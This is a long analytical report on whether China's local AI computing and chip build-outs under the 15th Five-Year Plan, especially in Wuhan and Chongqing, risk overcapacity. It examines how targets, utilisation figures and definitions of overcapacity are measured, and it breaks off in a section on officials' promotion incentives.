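# Overcapacity risks in China's local AI and chip hubs under the 15th Five-Year Plan

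## The five-year plan, Wuhan, Chongqing and the warning of March 2026

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets out the government's economic priorities for 2026 to 2030, refers to artificial intelligence throughout. Provinces and cities have followed with their own plans for computing centres, chips, AI firms and electric vehicles. They include Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China, and Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, both large inland cities. In March 2026 the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported warnings from analysts that supply was leading the growth of such clusters, which could outgrow viable demand, meaning demand from users who pay a price that covers the full cost without a subsidy. Overcapacity is capacity beyond what such users will buy over a normal business cycle.

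### How a national plan becomes a city's task list

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning agency, drafted most of the plan over about a year, consulting ministries, local governments and firms, according to *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Kreab. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, approved the text on 12 March 2026 (Harris, *Plenums and Plans in China*, 2026). Many of its 62 chapters set directions more than amounts. The preamble promises "guidance and regulation for the conduct of social actors", in EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Many of the deadlines and named offices come further down.

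Provinces and cities write their own versions of the five-year plan and reuse the national wording. Chapter 12 of the national outline is titled "Strengthened Efficient Supply of Computing Power, Algorithms, and Data". Hubei's provincial plan, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in April, opens its section on digital foundations with nearly the same phrase, and so does the proposal of Wuhan's Party committee. All three texts call for strengthening supply. The financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2025) summarised Wuhan's proposal on 22 December, almost three months before parliament passed the national plan. Wuhan's officials did not need to wait for the outline because it follows recommendations that the Party's Central Committee had already issued.

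Chongqing has the rank of a province, so it reports directly to Beijing, and its documents show the last step most clearly. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its guideline on AI Plus, the national programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. The city responded in December with an action plan, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). It issued a computing plan, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), on 15 June 2026, and an AI plan for the full five years, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), on 31 July.

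The June plan has fourteen numbered tasks, each followed by a list of the offices that must carry it out. An annex sets targets for 2026 and 2027 on ten measures, most with a 2025 figure for comparison. The city's big-data bureau is on all fourteen lists. Only two offices are responsible for building up computing capacity with Xinjiang, the region in China's far north-west, while eight, including the education and health commissions, are responsible for encouraging use of the computing. It will therefore be much easier to tell who is at fault if the machines don't arrive than if the users don't.

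### AI, computing and chips in the national plan

In DigiChina's forum of China specialists, *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the 2021 plan. A commentator in Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the new plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The two observations are compatible, because the plan mentions AI often but with less fanfare than the recent success of Chinese models might lead one to expect.

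The plan's main AI programme is AI Plus, and *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the outline calls for its full implementation. The programme's best-known targets come from the August 2025 guideline, which calls for AI devices, applications and agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035.

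In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, argues that these figures, including the 90 per cent, are signals rather than hard targets. They show Party officials and firms where the centre expects them to put their effort, while the detailed roadmaps are in sector and provincial plans.

Chongqing's documents support her point. In its December action plan, the municipal government set annual targets of more than 70 per cent penetration in 2026 and more than 80 per cent in 2027. It had turned what was only a signal in Beijing into a target and moved it forward by a year. None of its plans defines penetration, whether as a share of firms, people or devices. The June table puts the 2025 level at 50 per cent, but the July table, six weeks later, has a dash in the same place.

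The national plan is more specific about the forms of computing support than about the amounts. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society lists those forms: hub clusters, "ultra-large" clusters of AI machines, state purchases of computing services, leasing, sites near green electricity and lower prices for small firms. The same chapter of the plan calls for "orderly construction". The Business Times reported in *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) that central agencies were drafting a blueprint in June 2026 for a linked network of computing hubs.

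Chips get similar treatment. Triolo finds a push to build up the whole supply chain, from processors and optical devices to industrial software, under pressure from American export controls, but no single headline target for capacity or performance. The plan for electronics manufacturing, released in September, gives figures and lists "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" as the first of 17 tasks. As Chi reports in *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the ministries want the industry's revenue to exceed 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, about 10 trillion more than now. That requires growth of around 8 per cent a year. Revenue grew by 18.5 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the sales target is not ambitious.

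The outline also aims to lift the core digital industries to 12.5 per cent of GDP, according to National Record's *China ramps up high-stakes tech race with US* (2026), from a little over 10.5 per cent in 2025. These industries must therefore grow faster than the rest of the economy over the five years. Household consumption would have to absorb part of the output. The planners promised a "notable" increase in consumption but gave no figure, Chu, Chen and Baptista (2026) reported.

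### How the plans count computing power

Chinese officials measure computing centres by speed, usually in PFLOPS (10^15 arithmetic operations a second), shortened to "P" in plans. A thousand P make one EFLOPS. Wuhan announced a goal of 15,000 P, which GMT8 Press' *Wuhan initiates construction of a super large-scale AI city* (2026) equated with 7.5 million high-performance computers working in parallel.

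The same machine can also have several performance ratings, because AI chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. National totals use FP16, a format with 16 binary digits per number, as Tao notes in *China's AI compute centers* (2025). Chongqing's tables give PFLOPS without stating the format, so comparisons between cities are rough.

China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, by the national count. A year later it had 2,185, a rise of 177 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Tao cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that China would reach 2,782 EFLOPS only in 2028, so China has built capacity much faster than IDC expected in 2025.

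All these figures describe what the machines could do at full speed. How many hours they ran, and whether anyone paid, are separate questions.

### Wuhan

Both cities had earlier development to build on. During the previous five-year plan, several inland hubs developed niches in technology, logistics and green industry, while the central government funded transport links, according to The Star's *Big dreams, shiny projects and regional inequalities in China's inland cities* (2025).

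Wuhan specialises in optics. Optics Valley, the high-tech zone in the east of the city, is named after its makers of optical fibre, lasers and optical components, such as YOFC and Accelink. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and servers, is also based there. YMTC will raise output at its Wuhan plant in 2026 and is unlikely to add further capacity before 2028. DIGITIMES's *Global supply chain* (2026) reported in April that the risk of oversupply looked limited. Memory sells on a world market, so YMTC's expansion depends far less on demand in Wuhan than a local computing centre does. The recent failure of Hongxin, a chip foundry in Wuhan, is also a warning for the city.

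In its proposal of December 2025, Wuhan's Party committee said that over the five years the city should become a "first-tier city" in the digital-intelligent economy, bring AI Plus to every industry, build a layered supply of computing power, and speed up the development and manufacture of high-end AI chips. On 3 February 2026 the city held a conference to launch the work, with an action plan for 2026 to 2028, a list of projects and a compilation of policies, according to China Services Info's *Wuhan aims to become leading city in digital intelligent economy* (2026). The city aims to create 225 AI products over three years across industry, services, education, culture and tourism, healthcare and urban renewal, and to have more than 15,000 P of computing power by 2028.

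The city also issues task lists, including one for AI training data in 2026, *武汉市2026年高质量数据集建设任务专项清单*, which is organised by industry. The row for optoelectronics calls for a dataset of device tests, process settings, pictures of defects and logs from optical networks, and lists intended uses such as automatic defect detection on the production line. Defect detection is close to a real customer's problem, since factories already pay people to look for defects. Other support is open to anyone willing to build. *Wuhan* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reported that in February the city offered subsidies of up to 5 million yuan in a programme for one-person AI companies.

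By July the city had passed its product goal several times over, at least by one count. Ma (2026), a reporter for Hubei Daily, gives more than 500 use cases and more than 1,200 agents at work, and describes the use of many small applications to make up for having few large firms as "human-wave tactics". On a Forbes list of China's top 50 AI companies, Wuhan was well behind Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. Ma also reports that sales invoices in the core digital industries came to 458.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 30.1 per cent. That is real revenue, but the category includes electronics manufacturing and telecoms, so the total is weak evidence of who pays for agents.

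The Wuhan Municipal Government's digital-economy plan of March 2025, *武汉市加快推进数字经济高质量发展实施方案*, set market targets for 2027, including online retail sales above 500 billion yuan and data trading worth 5 billion yuan. The city's headline numbers of February 2026 were instead counts of machines and products.

### Chongqing

Chongqing makes cars, and its government's 2026 work plan backs Changan, Seres and Great Wall, which all have plants there, in raising production of electric and connected vehicles, according to iChongqing, the city's English-language news site. The industry is already notorious for overcapacity. The city's chip plans are largely tied to cars. The work plan includes a goal of achieving breakthroughs in automotive-grade chips, and the June computing plan adds a platform to test them. In March, city officials listed semiconductor manufacturing and state-backed industrial investment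 among their priorities, alongside cars and AI, as Zheng reports in *Chongqing Targets EVs, AI and Chipmaking* (2026).

Chongqing's factories are its strongest case for building AI capacity. By the end of 2025 the city had 1,231 digital workshops and 211 smart factories, according to Yang's *Chengdu-Chongqing Eyes AI Breakthrough as China Expands "AI Plus" Initiative* (2026). Deng Lanyan, of a Chongqing economic research institute, told Yang that the city's strength is in industrial uses of AI. She added that Chongqing and neighbouring Chengdu, which together form one of the national hub nodes for computing, still lag behind Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in firms, talent and total computing capacity.

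The city's June plan is meant to close that gap. In 2025 Chongqing had 30,000 P of "schedulable" AI computing, meaning capacity that a dispatch platform can assign to users. The target is 50,000 P for 2026 and 100,000 P for 2027. Over the same two years, the number of AI Plus uses should rise from 30 to 100, and the number of firms using computing power from 2,000 to more than 10,000. The July plan sets a computing target of 150,000 P for 2030. The 2027 target of 100,000 P is a little under 5 per cent of China's total in June 2026 and nearly seven times Wuhan's goal for 2028.

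Some of those machines will be in Xinjiang, about 2,000 kilometres away. Under a scheme called "Xinjiang computing into Chongqing", firms are to help build a computing base there, where renewable power is plentiful, with clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. The planners call it a "token factory", after the small units of text or other data by which AI companies bill their users. Two separate high-speed fibre routes would carry the work between Chongqing and Xinjiang, and in its July plan the city names Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, as the far end. Officials hope eventually to extend the route to Central Asia and South-East Asia and to sell computing across borders.

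"Schedulable" therefore seems to include computing that Chongqing can direct but does not house. Neither plan gives the split between computing inside the city and computing elsewhere. If officials in Xinjiang count the same machines towards their own totals, adding up local targets will overstate what China is building.

The July plan assigns industries to districts within the city. It names twelve districts and development zones for smart cars and fourteen for robots and other "embodied" AI, and several appear on both lists.

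### Capacity, use and revenue

A plan is supply-driven when builders aim for a capacity or investment figure before they have identified customers. One way to test for this is to check what each target measures.

| Government | Target | 2025 level | Goal | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Penetration of AI devices, agents and applications | not given | 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Use |
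| National | Core digital industries, share of GDP | over 10.5% | 12.5% by 2030 | Revenue (as value added) |
| National | Electronics manufacturing revenue | about 20 trillion yuan | over 30 trillion yuan by 2030 | Revenue |
| Wuhan | Total computing power | not given | over 15,000 P by 2028 | Capacity |
| Wuhan | New AI products | not given | 225 in three years | Capacity (products made, not sold) |
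| Chongqing | Schedulable AI computing | 30,000 P | 100,000 P by 2027, 150,000 P by 2030 | Capacity |
| Chongqing | High-quality datasets | 85 | 2,000 by 2027, 5,000 by 2030 | Capacity |
| Chongqing | AI companies | 392 | 1,000 by 2030 | Capacity |
| Chongqing | AI Plus uses | 30 | 100 by 2027, 200 by 2030 | Use |
| Chongqing | Firms using computing power | 2,000 | over 10,000 by 2027 | Use |
| Chongqing | Core AI industries | not given | over 250 billion yuan by 2030 | Revenue (the plan has "scale") |

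Chongqing's planners have considered demand. Three of the ten measures in the June table concern use, and the city expects the number of firms to grow fivefold while computing capacity grows a little over threefold. Capacity per firm would then fall from 15 P to 10 P.

The target of 10,000 users counts a firm that runs one small test the same as a carmaker that trains its driving software every night. The table has no row for hours of machine time sold, utilisation rates or prices, even though the June plan's goals include markedly better utilisation of general-purpose computing and a balance of supply and demand in AI computing. Under the June plan, the city also intends to expand its use of compute vouchers, local subsidies that cover some of a firm's computing costs, and to encourage districts to issue their own. In July Chongqing Municipal Government proposed further vouchers for data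 storage, data transmission and tokens. A firm that comes for the vouchers counts towards the target but may add nothing to viable demand.

Timing is a second weakness. Chongqing plans to add 120,000 P by 2030, with 70,000 due in the first two years, but the only revenue figure, 250 billion yuan, is not due until the end of the period. Neither document contains a forecast of how much computing the city's firms will want in between. One of the June plan's seven programmes has a title that translates roughly as "computing promotes demand", although demand would normally come first.

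The July plan labels eleven of its thirteen targets indicative. The two binding ones cover the content of training data and model output, not building, so officials should feel less pressure to build just to meet a target. But according to a note under the table, the targets do not limit the total that may enter the market, so the plan does not stop investors from going beyond 150,000 P.

### The warning and the planners' answer

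Channel NewsAsia's report was one of several to raise such concerns. *China's AI takes off*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, had already pointed in January to both "emerging overcapacity risks" and the shortage of advanced chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard for demand. Arcesati observed that local governments short of cash were joining AI Plus while many Chinese AI companies struggled to make a profit. Chen reported in *Backlash vs boom* (2026) that by July the rush had spread to towns and counties, some of which were winning investment away from major cities.

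The central government shares part of the diagnosis. The outline describes "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand" as "acute" and lists local government debt among the risks still to be defused. But in its annual report of March 2026, the NDRC undertook to "allow appropriate surplus capacity" in emerging industries to encourage competition and innovation (Trivium China, 2026). Tao describes a similar central policy of building computing capacity "moderately ahead" of current demand, with more than 30 cities working on AI computing centres. Chongqing's July plan uses the same phrase for the city's own computing capacity.

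Some idle capacity is therefore intended, and finding it would not by itself prove the analysts right. They need to show that the surplus is larger than the planners intended, or that it will last longer than the builders can afford. The terms "appropriate" and "moderately" have no numbers attached, so each city decides how far ahead of demand to build. The central government has given no sign of slowing down. On 3 November 2026, NDRC officials said that China would deepen AI Plus through the rest of the plan, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

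## What overcapacity means and how it is measured

### The definition

Economists have no agreed definition of overcapacity. The state news agency Xinhua uses the word when an industry's capacity exceeds market demand, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Overcapacity Problem Depends on Who You Ask*. Zhao Zhenhua of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, adds that the excess must persist. MERICS's *Beyond overcapacity* defines overcapacity as more capacity than a company, country or market can use profitably.

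*Industrial overcapacities, with a focus on China* (Mayr, Musitz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, defines overcapacity by two conditions. Capacity must grow faster than "economically viable demand" for five to seven years, and the excess must lead to unsold stock, lower prices and exports instead of closures.

Overcapacity is K − D(c), averaged over a business cycle, whenever the result is above zero. K is the output that a plant or centre can sustain, c is the full cost of one unit, and D(c) is the amount that users would buy at that price with their own money. Full cost covers power, staff, repairs, wear on machines and buildings, and a normal return on the money invested. It has to be calculated at a normal rate of use, because a half-empty centre spreads its fixed costs over few customers, and using its high actual cost per unit would make the excess look even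 larger.

Five to seven years is a reasonable test for a factory but a generous one for a computing centre, because AI hardware loses value quickly. Xinzhi Guanchasuo's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), a commentary on China's computing build-out, argues that AI computing can't sit idle until users arrive, as traditional infrastructure may be able to. After seven years without customers, an operator would have a building and a power connection but few machines worth renting. The operator also can't store unsold chip time the way a steel mill can store unsold steel. Inventories, which Mayr and colleagues found to be the main outlet for excess production in Chinese industry, therefore can't show overcapacity in computing.

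### Four things that are not overcapacity

A centre that opened in spring and is one-third full in autumn may simply be new. Rhodium Group's *Overcapacity at the Gate* treats temporary overcapacity as a normal and often harmless part of market cycles. It becomes structural when companies keep or add unused capacity regardless of profit or loss. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, has proposed measuring the number of days between a customer signing a contract and running its first stable task. This would help to tell the two apart, because machines waiting for signed customers to start should fill, while those without signed customers may not.

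**Building ahead of demand.** South Korea's government licensed several firms in the same industry and deliberately pushed capacity beyond what Koreans and early export customers would buy. The firms had to compete for foreign buyers and learned quickly. Japan also expanded ahead of demand, but its officials tried, with limited success, to contain the excess by coordinating investment and controlling entry. Mayr and colleagues draw on both cases to argue that a gap between capacity and demand does not by itself prove overcapacity. South Korea's strategy also had a downside, since overcapacity and financial fragility contributed to its crisis of 1997–98.

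A city that builds "moderately ahead" of demand ends up with overcapacity if paying users don't arrive in time.

Zheng describes three mismatches in Chinese computing, involving the type of capacity, when it is used and where it is located. Training a model takes a large cluster of chips, while inference (running a finished model for users) needs only small blocks of machines. Machines are scarce at peak hours and idle at night, with no cheaper night rate to spread the load. Customers are in places that lack power, not in the places where power is cheap.

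A computing centre can be too small to train a large AI model. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), training a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips with speeds measured in EFLOPS, while a centre of around 100 PFLOPS is enough for inference or for adapting a smaller model. Ten such centres in ten cities add up to one EFLOPS on paper, but they can't easily do the work of one cluster, because training depends on fast links between the chips. Xinzhi Guanchasuo notes that even inside one building, 1,000 poorly connected chips may do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones.

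Software also divides the market, because most AI developers write for CUDA, the American chipmaker Nvidia's software system, and moving their work to Chinese chips takes engineering time. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) lists software compatibility problems, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and users among the reasons why lower-tier capacity sits idle while advanced capacity runs short.

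Better software, faster links or a night tariff can remedy a mismatch, whereas the remedy for overcapacity is to stop building. But this distinction holds only while fixing the mismatch is affordable. If adapting a customer's software costs more than the computing is worth to that customer, the machines have no viable demand, even if there is a long queue for better ones. K and D(c) must therefore refer to one product in one market, because a national total can hide a shortage and a glut at the same time.

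A country that makes more cars than its people buy does not have overcapacity in those cars if foreigners buy the surplus at a price that covers full cost. Rhodium Group noted in 2024 that BYD and SAIC, the top Chinese exporters of electric cars, were running close to full capacity. They were looking abroad for better profits than they could earn at home.

The main statistical test in Mayr and colleagues does not separate such firms well. It takes the yearly growth in an industry's long-term assets, such as machinery, and subtracts the growth in its sales within China. If assets grow by 10 per cent and domestic sales by 6 per cent, the "capacity expansion gap" is 4 percentage points. A carmaker that builds a plant to serve profitable foreign customers widens the gap just as one that builds a plant without customers does. Mayr and colleagues also track margins and losses, which can help tell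 the two apart, but they count an unusually high export share as another sign of overcapacity.

Foreign governments often use "overcapacity" in a different sense, to describe the effects of Chinese output on other countries. Ebrahimi (2024), in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, infers that Washington worries about chip prices low enough to make important American firms depend on Chinese suppliers, while Brussels worries about the survival of European chipmakers. Even efficient and profitable Chinese plants could cause either problem.

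### Three hard cases

A hypothetical chip plant can process 10,000 wafers a month, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Each wafer costs $1,000 to make, including $600 for materials, power and other expenses that the owner would save by stopping production. At a market price of $700, the plant loses $3 million a month when running at full capacity. The owner still does better by keeping every line running, because each wafer brings in $100 more than the owner would save by not making it. If customers would buy only 7,000 wafers a month at $1,000 each, the price that covers the full cost, the plant has overcapacity of 3,000 wafers a month.

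High utilisation alone therefore doesn't rule out overcapacity. Ebrahimi cites a finding that Chinese chipmakers ran their plants harder than the global average in 2020–2023 and reads it as a sign that supply could not meet demand. That may well be right, but plants could also have run that hard by selling below cost. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require data on prices and margins. One bad year would not be enough to show overcapacity, since chip prices rise and fall with the business cycle.

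An unused computing centre does not have overcapacity if customers have signed contracts at a price that covers its full cost and must pay whether or not they use the machines. A letter of intent does not meet this condition because it is not a sale. A contract with another company owned by the same city may only move public money between accounts, unless that company has work to run or can resell the computing to someone who does.

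A subsidised centre that is always full is harder to judge. Suppose compute vouchers pay 40 per cent of every bill. If 70 per cent of the use would continue at full price, the other 30 per cent is overcapacity, even though no machine is idle. Nobody can observe that split while the vouchers last, so the closest evidence is how many customers renew after their vouchers run out. Free land and construction grants also hide overcapacity, because they let an operator break even at a price well below full cost.

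The subsidy may still be justified, since a city may decide that university research is worth paying for. A hospital that buys computing from its own budget for its own patients is an ordinary customer. But use that exists only because of a subsidy is a public expense that the city must be able to keep paying for.

### Why utilisation rates for computing disagree

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
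|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | Racks with equipment in them | Whether anyone rents or runs the equipment |
| Share of machines rented | Installed machines under contract | Whether the customer uses them, and at what price |
| Share of time chips are busy | Hours in which chips are working | Whether the work is useful, and who pays for it |
| Wafer output over capacity | Wafers processed, against what the plant can process | Prices and unsold stock |

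The first three measures apply to computing centres and can differ widely at the same site. For example, a centre with room for 1,000 machines might fill 90 per cent of its racks, so it holds 900 machines. If customers rent 60 per cent of those, 540 are rented. If the chips in the rented machines are busy half the time, that is equivalent to 270 machines running constantly. Real use of the site is then 27 per cent of its capacity (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5).

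The mayor can truthfully announce 90 per cent, the sales manager 60 per cent and the engineer 50 per cent. Multiplying the three gives real use of 27 per cent, but this works only because each figure is a share of the one before it. If the sales manager's 60 per cent were a share of all 1,000 places, real use would be 30 per cent.

The figure that determines an operator's income depends on how it charges. Customers who rent by the month pay for idle hours too, so income depends on the 54 per cent of the site under contract. If the operator charges by the token or by hours of actual use, income depends on the 27 per cent. Yicai Global reports that the industry is moving from renting out racks towards selling computing by use. This shifts the cost of idle hours from the customer to the operator, so a centre could start to lose money even if it keeps all its customers.

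A figure of 27 per cent does not mean that the other 73 per cent is excess. A chatbot company needs enough machines for its busiest hour and will leave some idle at night. Busy chips also lose time waiting for data, recovering from failures and saving their progress, so Xinzhi Guanchasuo separates the load on the chips from the useful training they complete. Its list of measures also includes the share of machines switched on and whether the computing has turned into paid orders. Paid orders are the closest of these measures to viable demand, provided that one knows the price and who pays it.

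The official figures have already caused this kind of confusion. Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, report that rack occupancy across China's computing facilities was 71.4 per cent at the end of June. Xinhua's English service called this the "overall utilization rate", which a foreign reader would naturally take to mean that the machines were working about 70 per cent of the time. China's AI centres sold or otherwise put to use only 36.8 per cent of their available chip-hours in 2025, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). The two figures differ because they measure different things at different dates, and the rack figure also covers facilities unrelated to AI.

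### Why a chip plant is never quite full

China's National Bureau of Statistics measures industrial capacity utilisation each quarter by surveying about 110,000 firms and dividing the value of their output by the value of what they could produce. Capacity here means the output a firm can sustain over the long term, with its equipment running normally and its supplies assured. In the second quarter of 2026, utilisation was 73.0 per cent across industry, 70.8 per cent in carmaking and 78.7 per cent in electronics, according to the bureau's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026*. Chips are only part of the electronics category. The survey covers mining, manufacturing and utilities, but not computing centres.

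Other statisticians may define capacity differently. Engineering capacity is the most a plant could physically make, while economic capacity is the output that makes sense given its costs. Mayr and colleagues cite research from 1981 in which the economic definition gave utilisation rates about ten percentage points higher. The same plant could therefore report a rate of 75 or 85 per cent, depending on the definition.

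Chip plants normally run at 70 to 90 per cent of capacity, depending on the type of chip and on demand, according to *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, a 2024 commentary by Paul Triolo for the Washington think tank CSIS. Their tools are complex, run at high speed and need a lot of maintenance. Some plants reached 99 per cent during the pandemic chip shortage, and Triolo says they ran their tools too hard, too fast and for too long. He writes that if a plant stayed at that level for two or three years without a supply crisis, officials would have reason to worry about dumping, which means selling exports for less than the home price.

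Some spare capacity also protects customers. Tools break down, and fires, earthquakes and winter storms have stopped chip plants. During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, there was no slack. Carmakers had cancelled their chip orders, and when demand for cars came back within months, the plants were slow to switch production. Ebrahimi puts the car industry's losses at more than $210 billion.

CSIS reports that some people in the industry consider 15 to 20 per cent excess capacity optimal, though they have not based this on measurement. Carmakers get much of the benefit of this reserve, while chipmakers bear the cost. If customers pay enough to cover the reserve, for example through long-term contracts, it is part of the service they are buying and should be subtracted from K in the formula above before calculating any excess.

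Analysts set different thresholds for normal capacity use. Rhodium Group considers a chip plant full at 80 per cent and treats a lower rate as a sign of overcapacity, but it considers 70 to 80 per cent healthy for a car plant. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, uses 85 per cent as the threshold for tight conditions in manufacturing generally. A chip plant running at 79 per cent is just below full by Rhodium's benchmark, well short of tight by Bruegel's and normal by Triolo's. A single reading in that range is weak evidence for or against overcapacity.

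The trend in utilisation is more informative than a single reading, but it can still fail to reveal overcapacity. In the Chinese industries that Mayr and colleagues studied, average utilisation fell only from 78 per cent in 2017 to 75 per cent in 2024, because firms kept producing. Over roughly the same period, stocks rose relative to sales and the share of loss-making firms increased in all fourteen industries.

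For computing, the equivalent signs would be falling rental prices and operators running at a loss. These prices should become easier to follow because the data company SMM published an index of them in November 2026.

### The warning as an argument

The analysts' warning about local AI and chip hubs rests on three premises:

1. Cities choose projects for reasons other than paying demand.
2. The capacity they build will exceed viable demand.
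3. The excess will last, because building continues and weak projects do not close.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to establish lasting overcapacity. Premise 1 explains what causes it, and so why to expect it in many cities at once. If premise 1 were false, there could still be a glut, but only the ordinary kind that occurs when private investors misjudge a market. If premise 2 is false, the warning fails altogether. If only premise 3 is false, cities face the much smaller problem of some bad years and some write-offs.

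**The motives of cities.** Huxiu argues that local governments work to targets for investment, racks and PFLOPS, while companies look at chip-hours and the cost of running models. Damien Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) argues that Beijing wants computing centres in western China partly to absorb surplus wind and solar power. That aim doesn't depend on computing customers, though cheap power also lowers the full cost and could attract some.

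The premise would be doubtful if most projects broke ground only after outside customers had signed, if cities added machines in stages as orders came in, or if they regularly cancelled projects that found no customers. It would also count against the premise if private investors put in their own money without a local guarantee. Busy centres would not count against it, because a project that a city chose for the wrong reasons can still attract customers by luck.

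The best evidence that capacity has not outgrown viable demand would be rental prices that hold steady or rise as capacity grows, together with customers who renew at full price once their vouchers end. This evidence would have to come from the same kind of machine in the same market, because AI companies queuing for the best chips in Beijing don't show that anyone wants an older cluster in a distant county.

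At the conference Yicai Global covered, Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply, though his company sells cloud services and benefits from that impression. Damien Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American technology companies outspent the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. That makes a general excess in China less likely, but it doesn't show that a particular city has customers. Ma also suggests that Chinese companies may spend less partly because they can use state-backed centres.

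**How long an excess would last**

Rhodium Group argues that Chinese firms with thin margins kept adding capacity in the wave of factory building that began in 2020 because they had learned from earlier episodes that the largest firms would survive a government-forced consolidation, whether or not they were healthy. Meanwhile, banks and officials kept loss-making companies alive.

The premise would be wrong if lenders refused to refinance failed centres, those centres closed or sold their machines, and new construction slowed where rents were falling. Demand could also grow fast enough to use the spare capacity. A further possibility, specific to computing, is that the excess shrinks as chips become obsolete, provided that nobody pays to replace them.

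Some Chinese economists reject the idea that the state lets excess capacity persist. The East is Read's *Chinese government and overcapacity* cites textiles, where the government cut capacity in the late 1990s and severe overcapacity has not returned. The case shows that a glut can end, but it also gives the idea some support, because the government had to step in after the market failed to push weak mills out. Mergers alone would be little evidence that a glut had ended. According to MERICS, Beijing reduced the number of companies in steel, aluminium and other heavy industries in the 2010s but wrote off little of the excess capacity.

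## Why local governments choose the same industries

Local plans for 2026 to 2030 are very similar, which suggests that cities aren't picking industries by looking at who would buy the output. If they were, the plans of a port, a steel town and a tourist city should differ, because their customers do. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) reports more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the 31 provincial outlines, or about 45 per province, close to the 52 in the national plan. Twenty-three provinces want to strengthen or improve their computing infrastructure, and 27 want to build high-quality datasets. In December 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN listed AI, humanoid robots and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft as priorities for provinces and major cities. Zhejiang's draft plan aims for rapid progress on chips of 3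 to 7 nanometres. Chen's *China's Zhejiang targets 3- to 7-nanometre AI chip breakthroughs* notes that Shenzhen and Shanghai are also backing the national push for home-grown technology.

Counting words is a crude way to measure duplication, and the projects themselves are better evidence. AI has uses in most industries, so 45 mentions in one plan don't necessarily show that it duplicates others. Eight provinces are also missing from the list for computing infrastructure.

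### Small places with large projects

In July 2026 Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, announced a computing park in Shatian, one of its small coastal towns. Chen reports that the park will cost 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion), cover 9,000 acres of a barren island, and is due to be finished by 2030. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre. This phase has a capacity of 15,000 P, about as much as the whole city of Wuhan is aiming for by 2028. The finished centre will have double the first phase's capacity.

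A small place can be a suitable site. Jiashan borders Shanghai, and Dongguan lies between Guangzhou and Shenzhen, so both could serve customers in those neighboring cities. But those customers can also rent from any other place that chose the same industry.

In June 2026, articles by Lian (2026) and others in the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics profiled three more cities, which have different reasons to build computing centres. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has some of the cheapest electricity in China and sells computing to distant customers. It already has more than 125,000 P and hopes to exceed 400,000 P by the end of the year. Meishan, near Chengdu, has a 232 P centre run by a satellite company, which uses it to analyse images of farmland. Taizhou, a city of private manufacturers in Zhejiang, has a 400 P centre that has adapted AI models for 60 private firms.

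These cases give some support to the official claim that regions are following "differentiated" paths. People's Daily also reports that Ningxia plans datasets for its wine industry and for Chinese–Arabic text, Fujian plans one for maritime affairs, and Anhui wants an AI model for electric vehicles. Zhang Kailin, an official at the NDRC, said regions should set priorities that suit their own resources and industries and avoid "blind expansion". A year earlier, Xi Jinping had asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

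These differences are mostly in data and uses, though. The hardware differs much less, since a chip in Ningxia can do the same work as one in Fujian, although power costs and data transmission delays vary. A province with a unique wine dataset can therefore still add the same kind of computing capacity as 22 others before it.

### What earns an official a promotion

The Party's Organization Department manages the appointment, assessment and promotion of officials at every level. China has 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures (mostly cities), 2,853 counties and about 40,500 townships, so many officials compete for few higher posts. According to *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (2026), the overwhelming majority of officials who are not promoted in their first term stay at the same rank for the rest of their lives.

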